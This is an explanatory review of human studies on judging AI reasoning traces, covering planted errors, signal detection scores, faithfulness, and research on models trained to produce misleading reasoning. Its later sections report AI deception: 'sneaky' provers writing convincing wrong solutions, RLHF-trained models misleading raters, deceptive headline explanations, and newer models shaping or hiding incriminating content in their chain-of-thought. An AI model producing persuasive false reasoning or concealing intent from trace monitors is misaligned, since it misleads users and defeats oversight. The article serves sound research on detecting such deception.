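# Can people tell manipulated AI reasoning from honest reasoning? What human studies show about trusting chain-of-thought

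## What a reasoning trace is, and what a reader can be asked to judge

Chain-of-thought is the practice of having an AI language model write intermediate steps before its answer. The verbatim text of those steps is called a reasoning trace. Developers get traces by asking for them ("think step by step") or by training models with rewards and examples that favour working in stages. Chain-of-thought often improves answers, especially in mathematics. Readers also use the trace to decide whether to believe the answer.

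That trust can be misplaced for several reasons. A trace may contain a mistake, someone may have deliberately made it misleading, or it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers choose which of these problems to ask readers about, and their choices differ so much that two studies of "trust in AI reasoning" can have very little in common.

The example used throughout comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025): what is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm? A typical trace, shortened, runs: the perimeter is the sum of the three sides; by Pythagoras, the third side is √(25 + 144) = √169 = 13 cm; so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

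### Raw traces, summaries and later explanations

The software developer Armin Ronacher describes a reasoning trace as ordinary output that the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer, with special markers so that software can separate the two. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the scratchpad helps. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps, however hard the problem is. A model that writes down partial results can build on them in the next pass, and so can take as many steps as the problem needs. This gives some reason to expect the written steps to affect the answer, though it doesn't show that they did in any particular case.

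Raw traces are tiring to read. OpenAI says they can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people diagnose faulty traces, participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, and they lost track of the reasoning where a trace went back to correct itself.

Most people who use the leading commercial models never face this problem, because the companies don't show them the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they have to request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw traces of its hosted models and supplies a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. When Google replaced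 raw thoughts with summaries, its product manager Logan Kilpatrick defended the change partly by saying that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

Some models expose their raw chain-of-thought. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a service that returns the chain-of-thought in a separate field from the answer, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers a family of models that anyone can download and read the traces of.

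Summarizing a trace can remove a bad step, tidy up a muddled one or introduce a mistake. If people in a study catch 60% of the errors in raw traces, that is weak evidence of how many a Claude or Gemini user would catch from a summary, even if the original trace contained the same errors.

A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after the answer, separately from the trace. Unlike a trace, it comes too late to influence that answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got 95. They looked inside the model and found that it had combined a rough estimate with remembered addition facts, but its explanation described ordinary column addition.

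The term "post-hoc reasoning" can mislead. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses it for steps that a model writes before its answer when it has in effect already settled on that answer. These steps are still a trace because they come before the answer, even if they don't affect it.

### Four questions about one triangle

Someone reading the triangle trace may want to know whether the answer is right, whether each step is valid, whether anybody created the text to mislead, or whether these steps produced the answer. The cases below, all invented or adapted for the same problem, show how much the answers to these questions can differ. They rely on the coincidence that this triangle's area in square centimetres is also 30.

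| What happened | Right answer? | Every step valid? | Made to mislead? | Steps produced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds 13, adds the sides and gets 30 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model writes the same words, but took 30 from memory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model halves 5 × 12, which gives the area, and calls the result the perimeter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The model gives the third side as 16, then adds 13 and gets 30 | Yes | No | No | No |
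| A researcher changes 13 to 14, and the model carries on from there to 31 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The slip from 16 to 13 is Barez and colleagues' example of an error that a model corrects silently. The edit from 13 to 14 is a planted error, a single known flaw that researchers put into an otherwise sound trace. Planting an error works because a model restarted from an altered trace can't distinguish the alteration from its own writing, as the Canadian AI institute Amii explains in *Unreliable narrators* (2026).

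A reader can check by hand whether 30 is right and whether each step holds. The other two questions are about how the text was produced, which the text doesn't fully record. The honest derivation and the one written around a remembered answer are word for word the same, so only an experiment on the model could tell them apart. The area mistake might be the model's own, or a researcher might have inserted it to see whether anyone would notice.

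A benign trace is one that a model produced without any attempt to insert errors or mislead. It may still be wrong, as the area trace is. A manipulated trace is one that somebody deliberately changed or produced so that it contains a flaw or leads to a wrong answer. Manipulation ranges from changing one digit to writing a whole argument to persuade readers of a false conclusion. Readers may well notice clues to manipulation, such as a step that seems too convenient, but they have no direct evidence of it.

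### Validity and faithfulness

A reasoning trace is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues insist on separating the two and propose different checks for each. For validity, they want mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof through a proof checker, and they treat judgments of plausibility as weaker evidence. For faithfulness, they suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays 30 however the line about Pythagoras is changed, that line is poor evidence of how the model got 30.

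*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states this idea more formally, using P for the prompt, C for the chain-of-thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, everything in the prompt that bears on the answer reaches it through the written steps (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, information bypasses the steps and goes straight from the prompt to the answer (P → A), as with the remembered 30. One of the paper's tests, completeness, requires that the prompt provide almost no further information about the answer once C is known. In symbols, the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) should be close to zero.

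*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with the standard distinction between a plausible explanation, which satisfies a person, and a faithful one, which matches the model's process. A study that asks people how convincing they find a trace measures plausibility. This is useful to know because convincing text influences readers, but a trace can score high and still contain invalid steps or steps that had no effect on the answer.

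Even specialists mix correctness with faithfulness. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. By that definition the area trace is unfaithful, although the model did exactly what it wrote. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual traces, instructs AI judges to accept a mistaken trace as faithful if the mistake was a genuine part of the reasoning, but it also lists logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps as signs of unfaithfulness. Such signs can be useful, because a leap from 16 to 13 does suggest that something missing from the trace supplied the 13. But a judge who relies on them will partly be grading logic, and could reject a trace that accurately records muddled reasoning or accept a fabricated one that reads smoothly.

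### When a study tests one question and answers another

Researchers often collect data on one of the four questions and draw a conclusion about another. Suppose a team plants arithmetic errors in traces, finds that people miss half of them, and concludes that people cannot recognise deceptive AI. The experiment tested whether people could judge validity, but the conclusion is about intent, which nobody was asked to judge. Another team might find that people accept more wrong answers when a trace comes with them, and conclude that people can't follow the steps. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether people were unable to follow the steps or skipped them.

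The habit extends well beyond studies of human raters. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build chain-of-thought into a model or dataset also present it as a way to make the model interpretable, which in effect assumes the text is faithful because it is readable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. Nwadike and colleagues object to a similar habit in AI benchmarks, where developers measure the accuracy of final answers and report it as reasoning ability, although a model can get the answer by recall or a shortcut.

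### Measuring whether a reader can tell

A rater's hit rate, the share of flawed traces they flag, is a misleading score on its own. Suppose a rater reads 40 traces, 20 with a planted error and 20 sound, and flags all 40. Their hit rate is 100%, even though they have shown no skill at telling flawed traces from sound ones. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound traces wrongly flagged, reveals this because it is also 100%.

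Signal detection theory, a body of methods that psychologists use for tasks of this sort, combines the two rates into two separate numbers. The first is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The second is the criterion:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area is left of the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% is left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

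The formulas treat each trace as arousing some degree of suspicion in the rater, who flags every trace above some cut-off. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound traces and another for flawed traces, which sits further to the right if the rater has any skill. The standard formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. A rater can move the cut-off at will, but the distance between the curves depends on the rater's ability.

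Four invented raters, each reading the same 40 traces, show what the numbers pick up:

| Rater | Flawed traces flagged (of 20) | Sound traces flagged (of 20) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 | 20 | 0 | −1.98 |
| Suspicious | 18 | 14 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Even-handed | 16 | 4 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 10 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

(The z of exactly 100% is infinite, so the first row counts 20 out of 20 as 20.5 out of 21, a common adjustment. The two z values are equal and cancel, which leaves d′ at zero.)

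The suspicious rater, who flags nearly everything and catches 18 of the 20 errors, ranks first by hit rate, and the reluctant rater ranks last. Ranking by sensitivity almost reverses the order. The reluctant rater misses half the errors but separates flawed traces from sound ones nearly as well as the even-handed rater, and would catch more if encouraged to object on less evidence. The suspicious rater has more trouble telling the two kinds of trace apart. With 40 items per person, all these figures would be rough, but sensitivity can't be computed at all if a study shows people only flawed traces.

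The meaning of these labels depends on the task. In studies where people judge answers, a hit means accepting a correct answer and a false alarm means accepting a wrong one, so a negative criterion indicates a rater who accepts too readily. In an error-spotting study, a negative criterion indicates a rater who objects too readily. Anyone who compares criteria across studies without checking which task was used could mistake gullible raters for suspicious ones.

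A hit also doesn't prove that the rater found the error. A rater who flags the trace with the altered 14 only because they dislike its phrasing still scores a hit. Researchers who want to rule this out ask for localisation, meaning the rater must point to the step that contains the error.

Sensitivity is always sensitivity to a particular difference. Suppose every manipulated trace in a set contains an error, and so does every benign one, because the model made mistakes of its own. A rater who found every error and flagged traces on that basis would flag the whole set, and their d′ for separating manipulated traces from benign ones would be zero.

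## Whether people notice errors planted in a trace

Validity is the easiest thing to test readers on, because researchers can plant an error in a sound trace and ask whether anything is wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 paid online workers in *Critical or Compliant?*. The readers beat chance on every type of error but missed most of the deleted steps. Park and colleagues posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in 2026, using newer AI models for part of the work.

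### One reader, one trace

Park and colleagues took 200 scenarios labelled morally acceptable and 200 labelled unacceptable from MORALISE, a benchmark of images with short descriptions of social situations. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote step-by-step reasoning that ended in a moral verdict. For each scenario, the team built one item that reached the benchmark's verdict and one that reached the opposite verdict, for a total of 800.

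The researchers left about a quarter of the traces clean and planted one error in each of the others. An AI model first picked out the sentences that mattered most to the verdict. For an omission, the researchers deleted one of these sentences and smoothed the surrounding text. For a contradiction, they reversed a sentence's claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For what they call a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported. AI and human checkers then looked for edits that had gone wrong.

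In a hypothetical example, a photo shows a woman taking an umbrella from a café's stand, and the caption states that she arrived without one. A clean trace includes both facts, the inference that the umbrella belongs to someone else, and the conclusion that taking it is wrong. A trace with an omission leaves out that she arrived without an umbrella. A trace with a contradiction includes that fact but later describes the umbrella as hers, and still ends with the conclusion that taking it is wrong. A trace with an invented detail adds that the owner is shouting after her.

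The researchers also randomly varied how confident the wording sounded. Hedged traces used words such as "may" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that".

Each worker saw one item and reported, in a fixed order, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error (yes or no), how much they agreed with the final judgment (1 to 7), and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments (1 to 7). Showing one item per person stopped people from learning what sort of error to look for, but it meant the study could measure only the sensitivity of the whole group, not of individuals. The study also didn't ask workers to point out the error, so some may have correctly answered "yes" without finding the planted one.

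Workers in the study by Park and colleagues seem to have read more carefully than skim-readers would, although the paper describes its yes/no question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny, close to ordinary skim-reading. Workers knew beforehand that they would have to say whether they had found an error, and the team discarded responses completed in under a minute. The median worker took 6.8 minutes over one short trace. Someone who opens a chatbot's reasoning out of curiosity hasn't been told to expect a question about errors and will probably catch fewer of them.

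### What readers flagged

| Trace | Readers who flagged an error | 95% interval | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 9.6–19.8% | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 32.6–46.6% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 62.6–75.4% | 1.51 | 0.26 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 59.5–72.6% | 1.44 | 0.30 |

The percentages and intervals come from Park and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages, using the clean traces for the false-alarm rate. For omissions, z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.155) is −1.02, so d′ is 0.75.

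A d′ of 0.75 is well above zero but not high. Readers with that sensitivity, shown a clean trace beside one with a missing step, would pick the flawed one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For contradictions and invented details, the figure would be about 85%. These numbers may slightly understate a typical reader's ability, because pooling people with different cut-offs tends to lower d′.

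Nearly 40% of readers flagged a trace with a missing step, but 15.5% flagged traces with nothing planted in them. After subtracting these false alarms, the missing step accounts for about 24 readers in every 100, a contradiction for about 54, and an invented detail for about 51.

All three criteria are positive, so the readers leaned towards answering "no error". Three in ten accepted a trace that contradicted itself, even though they had been warned that they would have to judge its reasoning. The traces were also short and tidy, with one flaw each, and Park and colleagues concede that real output often has mixed or subtler errors.

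### Why a missing step is hard to see

A careful reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but to notice an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needed and then see that it is missing. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives the same reason why omissions may be particularly hard to identify in AI-written notes.

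Medicine offers a rough comparison. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI-written summaries next to the source documents and highlighted important source sentences that the summaries had left out. Working unaided, they found 50.4% of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). That is better than the 39.4% in the moral scenarios, but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The clinicians had to find the particular sentences that were missing, and they could check each summary against the complete original. Someone reading a reasoning trace has the problem but no full version of the argument to compare the trace with.

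Readers may have rarely reported omissions because many of them saw the gap and didn't mind it, which would be less worrying than missing it. People often leave out steps. If the line about Pythagoras disappears from the triangle trace, "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" still makes sense to anyone who can supply the 13. The question was whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and after a deletion every remaining sentence may be true. A reader could notice the gap, fill it in and honestly answer "no". In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues allowed that some omissions may have looked too obvious to mention. Fox and colleagues similarly concede that a concise medical note can properly leave out things the patient said.

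The wording of the question probably matters a good deal. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge the same question as the human readers, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it caught 79%, with no more false alarms. The human readers did not have those definitions.

This objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. The researchers deleted sentences that their model had rated as important to the verdict, so most of the gaps should have mattered. But a step can be important and still be easy for readers to fill in. In the umbrella scene, the argument depends on the woman having arrived without an umbrella, which is also in the caption. The 39.4% is a fair estimate of how many people will object to a missing step when asked about errors, but a poorer basis for estimating how many fail to notice one.

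### Are missing steps common in real output?

Readers' difficulty in spotting omissions matters more if models often make them. In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues collected 1,200 traces from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used GPT-4 to label the errors. Omissions were the most common error in the commercial models, at 36–42%, while the open models produced more contradictions and invented details. Annotators also labelled 300 outputs from four models by hand, and omissions were again the most common error. The 2026 revision covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports the same result. Park and colleagues use the term "prevalence-detectability gap" to describe readers being worst at catching the error that models make most often.

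The ordering is plausible, but the revised paper gives little idea of how often current models make these errors. Its AI judge flagged 23% of GPT-5.2's traces as flawed. The same judge, with the same instructions, also flagged 20% of traces that people had checked and found clean. Suppose it catches 90% of real errors. Then it would flag about 23% of GPT-5.2's traces even if only 4% of them had anything wrong:

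0.90 × 4% + 0.20 × 96% ≈ 23%

The 23% figure also doesn't fit the reported sample size. The paper reports 50 scenarios per prompt, and 23% of 50 is 11.5 traces. Either the sample was larger or the figure is an average that the paper doesn't mention.

The judge's false alarms may well have inflated the omission count especially, because people disagree more often about whether a trace has explained enough than about whether it contradicts itself. When Park and colleagues' human annotators disagreed about whether a trace was clean, most disputes concerned borderline omissions, as did most disagreements between two AI judges.

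Clinical audits show a similar pattern to the hand-labelled sample. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 AI-written summary sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. In three other audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Those systems were summarising conversations and records, which mostly means deciding what to leave out, so the figures only indirectly support a claim about reasoning.

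### Agreement, trust and missed errors

Park and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that people often judge a trace by whether they like its verdict. They base this on ratings of agreement with the verdict and trust in the system, which had a correlation of 0.82, very high for two survey questions. Flagging an error was associated with lower agreement (−0.29) and lower trust (−0.45). Readers who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, only slightly below the 3.23 for clean traces. In 27.5% of omission trials, the reader missed the error and reported high reliance on the model.

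Some of these numbers are less alarming than they look. Readers didn't much trust even the clean traces, which averaged 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. The gap between 3.12 and 3.23 would also probably be wider if both averages covered only readers who found nothing wrong. The 3.12 average already leaves out everyone who flagged an error, but the 3.23 average includes the 15.5% who thought they had found one in a clean trace and who probably gave low ratings.

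The 27.5% also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which reports the same kind of figure as 42% of omission trials when the model reached the benchmark's verdict and 35% when it didn't. An overall average would have to fall between those two. The appendix counts a reader as highly reliant if either rating was 5 or more, and a stricter definition elsewhere could explain the difference. But the appendix table's margins of error are too narrow for about 100 readers per cell, so the table may come from different data. The published figures support only a range of about a quarter to two-fifths.

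The larger question is whether people check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Psychologists have studied a related effect, belief bias, for decades. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two invalid arguments with identical logic. People frequently accept the one concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but usually reject the one concluding that some cigarettes are not addictive. A believable conclusion could stop people from checking the logic, or it could make them readier to say "valid" however well they have checked. These explanations are easy to confuse. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier signal-detection study which suggested that the apparent effects of believability on people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments might be an artifact of unsuitable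 statistics.

The correlations in Park and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Readers answered the error question first, so those who had just reported an error had good reason to give lower ratings afterwards. That alone would produce the negative correlations. The link between agreement and trust can be explained the same way, because the trust question asked about similar judgments, and people who think the system has just got one wrong have reason not to trust it with the next.

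The experiment has better evidence, because the researchers controlled which verdict each reader saw. On clean traces, average agreement was 5.86 when the model reached the benchmark's verdict and 2.54 when it reached the opposite one. If agreement makes people careless, they should be worse at telling flawed traces from clean ones when they tend to share the verdict.

| Trace | Flagged, benchmark's verdict | Flagged, opposite verdict | d′, benchmark's verdict | d′, opposite verdict |
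|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 1.78 | 1.39 |

Readers caught more errors when the verdict was unpopular, but they also flagged far more clean traces, and their sensitivity was lower for all three error types. It looks like people who dislike a conclusion are more willing to say that the reasoning is bad, whether or not it is. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that some participants treated disagreement as evidence of an error.

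The drop in sensitivity is uncertain. With about 100 readers in each cell, the 4% false-alarm rate is about four people, and a few more would have changed d′ noticeably. Some of the 27% counted as false alarms may also have been justified. A trace that condemns something harmless by apparently sound steps must rest on a premise that most people would reject, and a reader could reasonably call that premise an error. In arithmetic, one could prove whether it was. Here the "right" verdict is whatever MORALISE's annotators agreed on, and Park and colleagues caution that this isn't moral truth. If many of those 27% had spotted a real weakness, sensitivity in that half of the study was better than the table shows.

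The effect on trust also depended on the verdict. Across all cases, an omission lowered average trust only from 3.23 to 2.86, and the paper describes trust as largely unchanged. But trust fell from 4.45 to 3.72 when the verdict matched the benchmark, and stayed at about 1.97 when it didn't, because readers already distrusted the system. Flawed reasoning therefore did reduce trust when readers had some to lose, but the verdict had a much larger effect.

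### Confident wording

Readers flagged 50.4% of hedged traces and 40.5% of confident ones, which used phrases like "it is evident that". If the three tones were equally common, the neutral rate must have been about 52%, so the difference comes from confident wording discouraging objections. Hedging didn't increase them. That counts against a recommendation in the first version of the paper to add hedges to explanations so that people would read more critically. Confident wording had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

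Park and colleagues call this suppressed scrutiny, meaning that people examine the reasoning less closely. But the 50.4% and 40.5% figures combine clean and flawed traces, so they measure how often people reported an error, whether or not there was one. A confident tone might make flawed traces harder to tell from clean ones, which would lower sensitivity. It might equally make readers demand more evidence before reporting an error, which would lower both hits and false alarms.

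Both accounts fit the published totals. The figures below are hypothetical, and assume that a quarter of the traces in each tone were clean.

| What confident wording changes | Tone | Flawed traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | All traces flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the willingness to object | Hedged | 61.4% | 17.5% | 50.4% | 1.22 |
| | Confident | 50.3% | 11.2% | 40.5% | 1.22 |
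| Only how suspicious flawed traces look | Hedged | 62.0% | 15.5% | 50.4% | 1.32 |
| | Confident | 48.8% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 0.99 |

The first version of the paper reports that confident wording lowered detection of every type of error by up to 10 percentage points relative to neutral wording, with the largest drop for omissions. This doesn't show that confident wording made errors harder to notice, because readers who had only become more reluctant to object would also flag fewer errors of every type.

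The distinction affects what might help. If confident wording makes readers reluctant to object, they could be told to object on weaker evidence, and would then catch more errors but raise more false alarms. If it hides the flaws, that advice would mostly produce false alarms, and removing words like "definitely" and "obvious" before anyone reads the trace would make more sense. In either case, users are less likely to challenge a mistake in a confident trace.

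One could separate the two accounts by comparing false alarms on clean traces across the tones, but this experiment is too small to do that well. About 67 readers saw the clean traces in each tone, so a fall in false alarms from 17.5% to 11.2% would be a drop from about twelve people to seven or eight.

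## Whether people can tell misleading reasoning from honest reasoning

An error inserted into a sound reasoning trace often contradicts the rest of the trace. Someone who writes a trace to mislead from the start can avoid this by making every later step agree with the false one.

In the triangle problem, an honest trace gives the third side as √(25 + 144) = √169 = 13. A misleading one could give it as √(25 + 171) = √196 = 14 and finish with a perimeter of 31 cm. The two traces use the same phrases in the same order, and the later arithmetic is correct in both. To reject the second, a reader has to know that 12² is 144 or work out the answer another way.

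### What remains when the style is the same

Honest and misleading reasoning may differ in vocabulary, length or tone when different writers produce them, but those clues mostly disappear when one model writes both and the misleading text resembles its ordinary work. Reasoning that reaches a wrong answer must still contain a false statement, an invalid step or a gap, which readers can find only by checking the steps. By this argument, readers can detect misleading reasoning only as well as they can work through the problem.

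Even a reader who caught every error would only separate correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, so they would also flag benign traces that contain the model's own mistakes.

One model can write in two recognisably different styles, so the premise about style isn't automatically true. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a single OpenAI model to solve school maths problems in two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller checking model rated as convincing, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it rated as convincing. The team also trained a very small classifier to identify which role had written a solution. By the end of the first round of training it was almost always right, but throughout the last round it did little better than chance. Under a different reward formula,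 the two roles stayed easy to tell apart. So training can remove the difference in style, but using a single model doesn't guarantee that the styles will match. People may also notice clues that a tiny classifier can't learn.

The argument matters more if models can shape their reasoning on request. In OpenAI's tests of March 2026, 13 models did so in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Newer models are much better at it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain-of-thought, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that reinforcement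 learning and model-generated training data can increase this kind of control. The tests measure whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding a keyword, so they don't show whether it could fool a careful reader.

### Text trained to convince

Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. One sneaky solution from late in training calculates the paint needed for 1,150 square feet of wall at 400 square feet per gallon. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow from that wrong result, giving four gallons instead of three and a share of $100 instead of $75 for each of two flatmates.

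The human result is weak, though, because it comes from a pilot in which 10 raters had one minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over a month. Fatigue would have lowered their accuracy on later rounds, just as subtler flaws would, and practice would have raised it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed and describe accuracy on the sneaky solutions as comparatively high. Their main study had 75 raters and nearly 16,000 judgments but didn't include the sneaky solutions.

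*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) has better data on readers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. People rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, this process can reward the chatbot for making them.

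Wen and colleagues compared a model's outputs from before and after such training. Thirty-five experienced readers saw an answer to a question about a long passage, with the model's argument for it, and had three minutes to judge the answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. The outputs were programs and arguments for a stated answer, not reasoning traces in the strict sense.

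| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters might have become more generous towards everything, right or wrong, but the other figures that Wen and colleagues report count against this. An approved wrong output adds equally to the error rate and to the overall approval rate, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

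error rate − approval rate = p(1 − 2h)

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct, and h is the share of correct outputs that raters approve. In programming, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and the approval rate by 14.3, so the left side, which is the difference between them, hardly changed. Wen and colleagues report that p hardly changed either, so h can't have risen much. Approval of wrong programs, however, rose by 18 points. If about half the answers in the reading task were correct, h rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 with the other reward. In all three settings, raters became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

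Raters put in no less effort after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more believable. Before training, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Park and colleagues' readers caught contradictions more often than any other planted error, so this training seems to have removed one of the clues that people use best.

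The models in this experiment, with 7 billion parameters each, are now outdated, and later work disputes why they became misleading. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the passages at all. Under those conditions, a model could learn to sound right but not to be right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

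The critics blame the missing text, but their results don't separate its effect from other possible causes. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, yet the original pattern didn't return. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if problems like this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that real raters often lack the time to check a long source.

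This dispute is about whether ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their criticisms don't undermine its finding that experienced raters with money at stake approved about two-thirds of the wrong arguments.

### Misleading explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding style constant. The researchers had GPT-3, now a very old model, explain why headlines were true or false. The honest and misleading explanations they selected didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

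Each of 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. The researchers told participants only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. The averages below come from adding the coefficients in the paper's regression table.

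| AI feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Misleading verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Misleading verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After misleading explanations, people rated false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones. Most of this effect came from the verdict, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. The explanation added another 0.25 to each change. (The paper's text gives falls of 1.72 and 0.72 for true headlines, but these are interaction terms, which have to be added to other coefficients to get the change in belief.) In a version with trivia statements and 610 people, explanations didn't significantly increase the effect of a misleading verdict.

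Danry and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the explanations were honest, but the table gives some idea of whether they could tell. When the AI answered "true" without explaining, readers rated headlines 1.23 points higher if the answer was honest (3.62 against 2.39). The AI's feedback was the same in both cases, so readers must have relied on the headline and their own knowledge. If misleading explanations had sounded suspicious, the gap would have been wider among people who read explanations, but it was slightly narrower, at 1.13. When the AI answered "false", the gap was 0.93 without explanations and 0.75 with them. The narrowing may be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that explanations helped readers tell when the AI was misleading them.

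Danry and colleagues also conclude that misleading explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because the misleading ones changed people's ratings more. That doesn't follow if people's initial ratings were already closer to the correct answer, because honest explanations then had less room to change them. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up by only one point, but down by three.

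### How far it depends on solving the problem

If the argument from shared style is right, people who can solve a problem should be much better at spotting misleading reasoning about it. None of these studies tested that directly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability. Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of cognitive reflection, but their scores made no significant difference. They also asked participants how much they knew about each topic.

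They suggest, based on another interaction term (+0.18), that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to misleading explanations of false headlines. But with the related coefficients included, each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge went with a change in belief of about −0.05. That is close to zero, so self-rated knowledge neither protected these readers nor made them more gullible.

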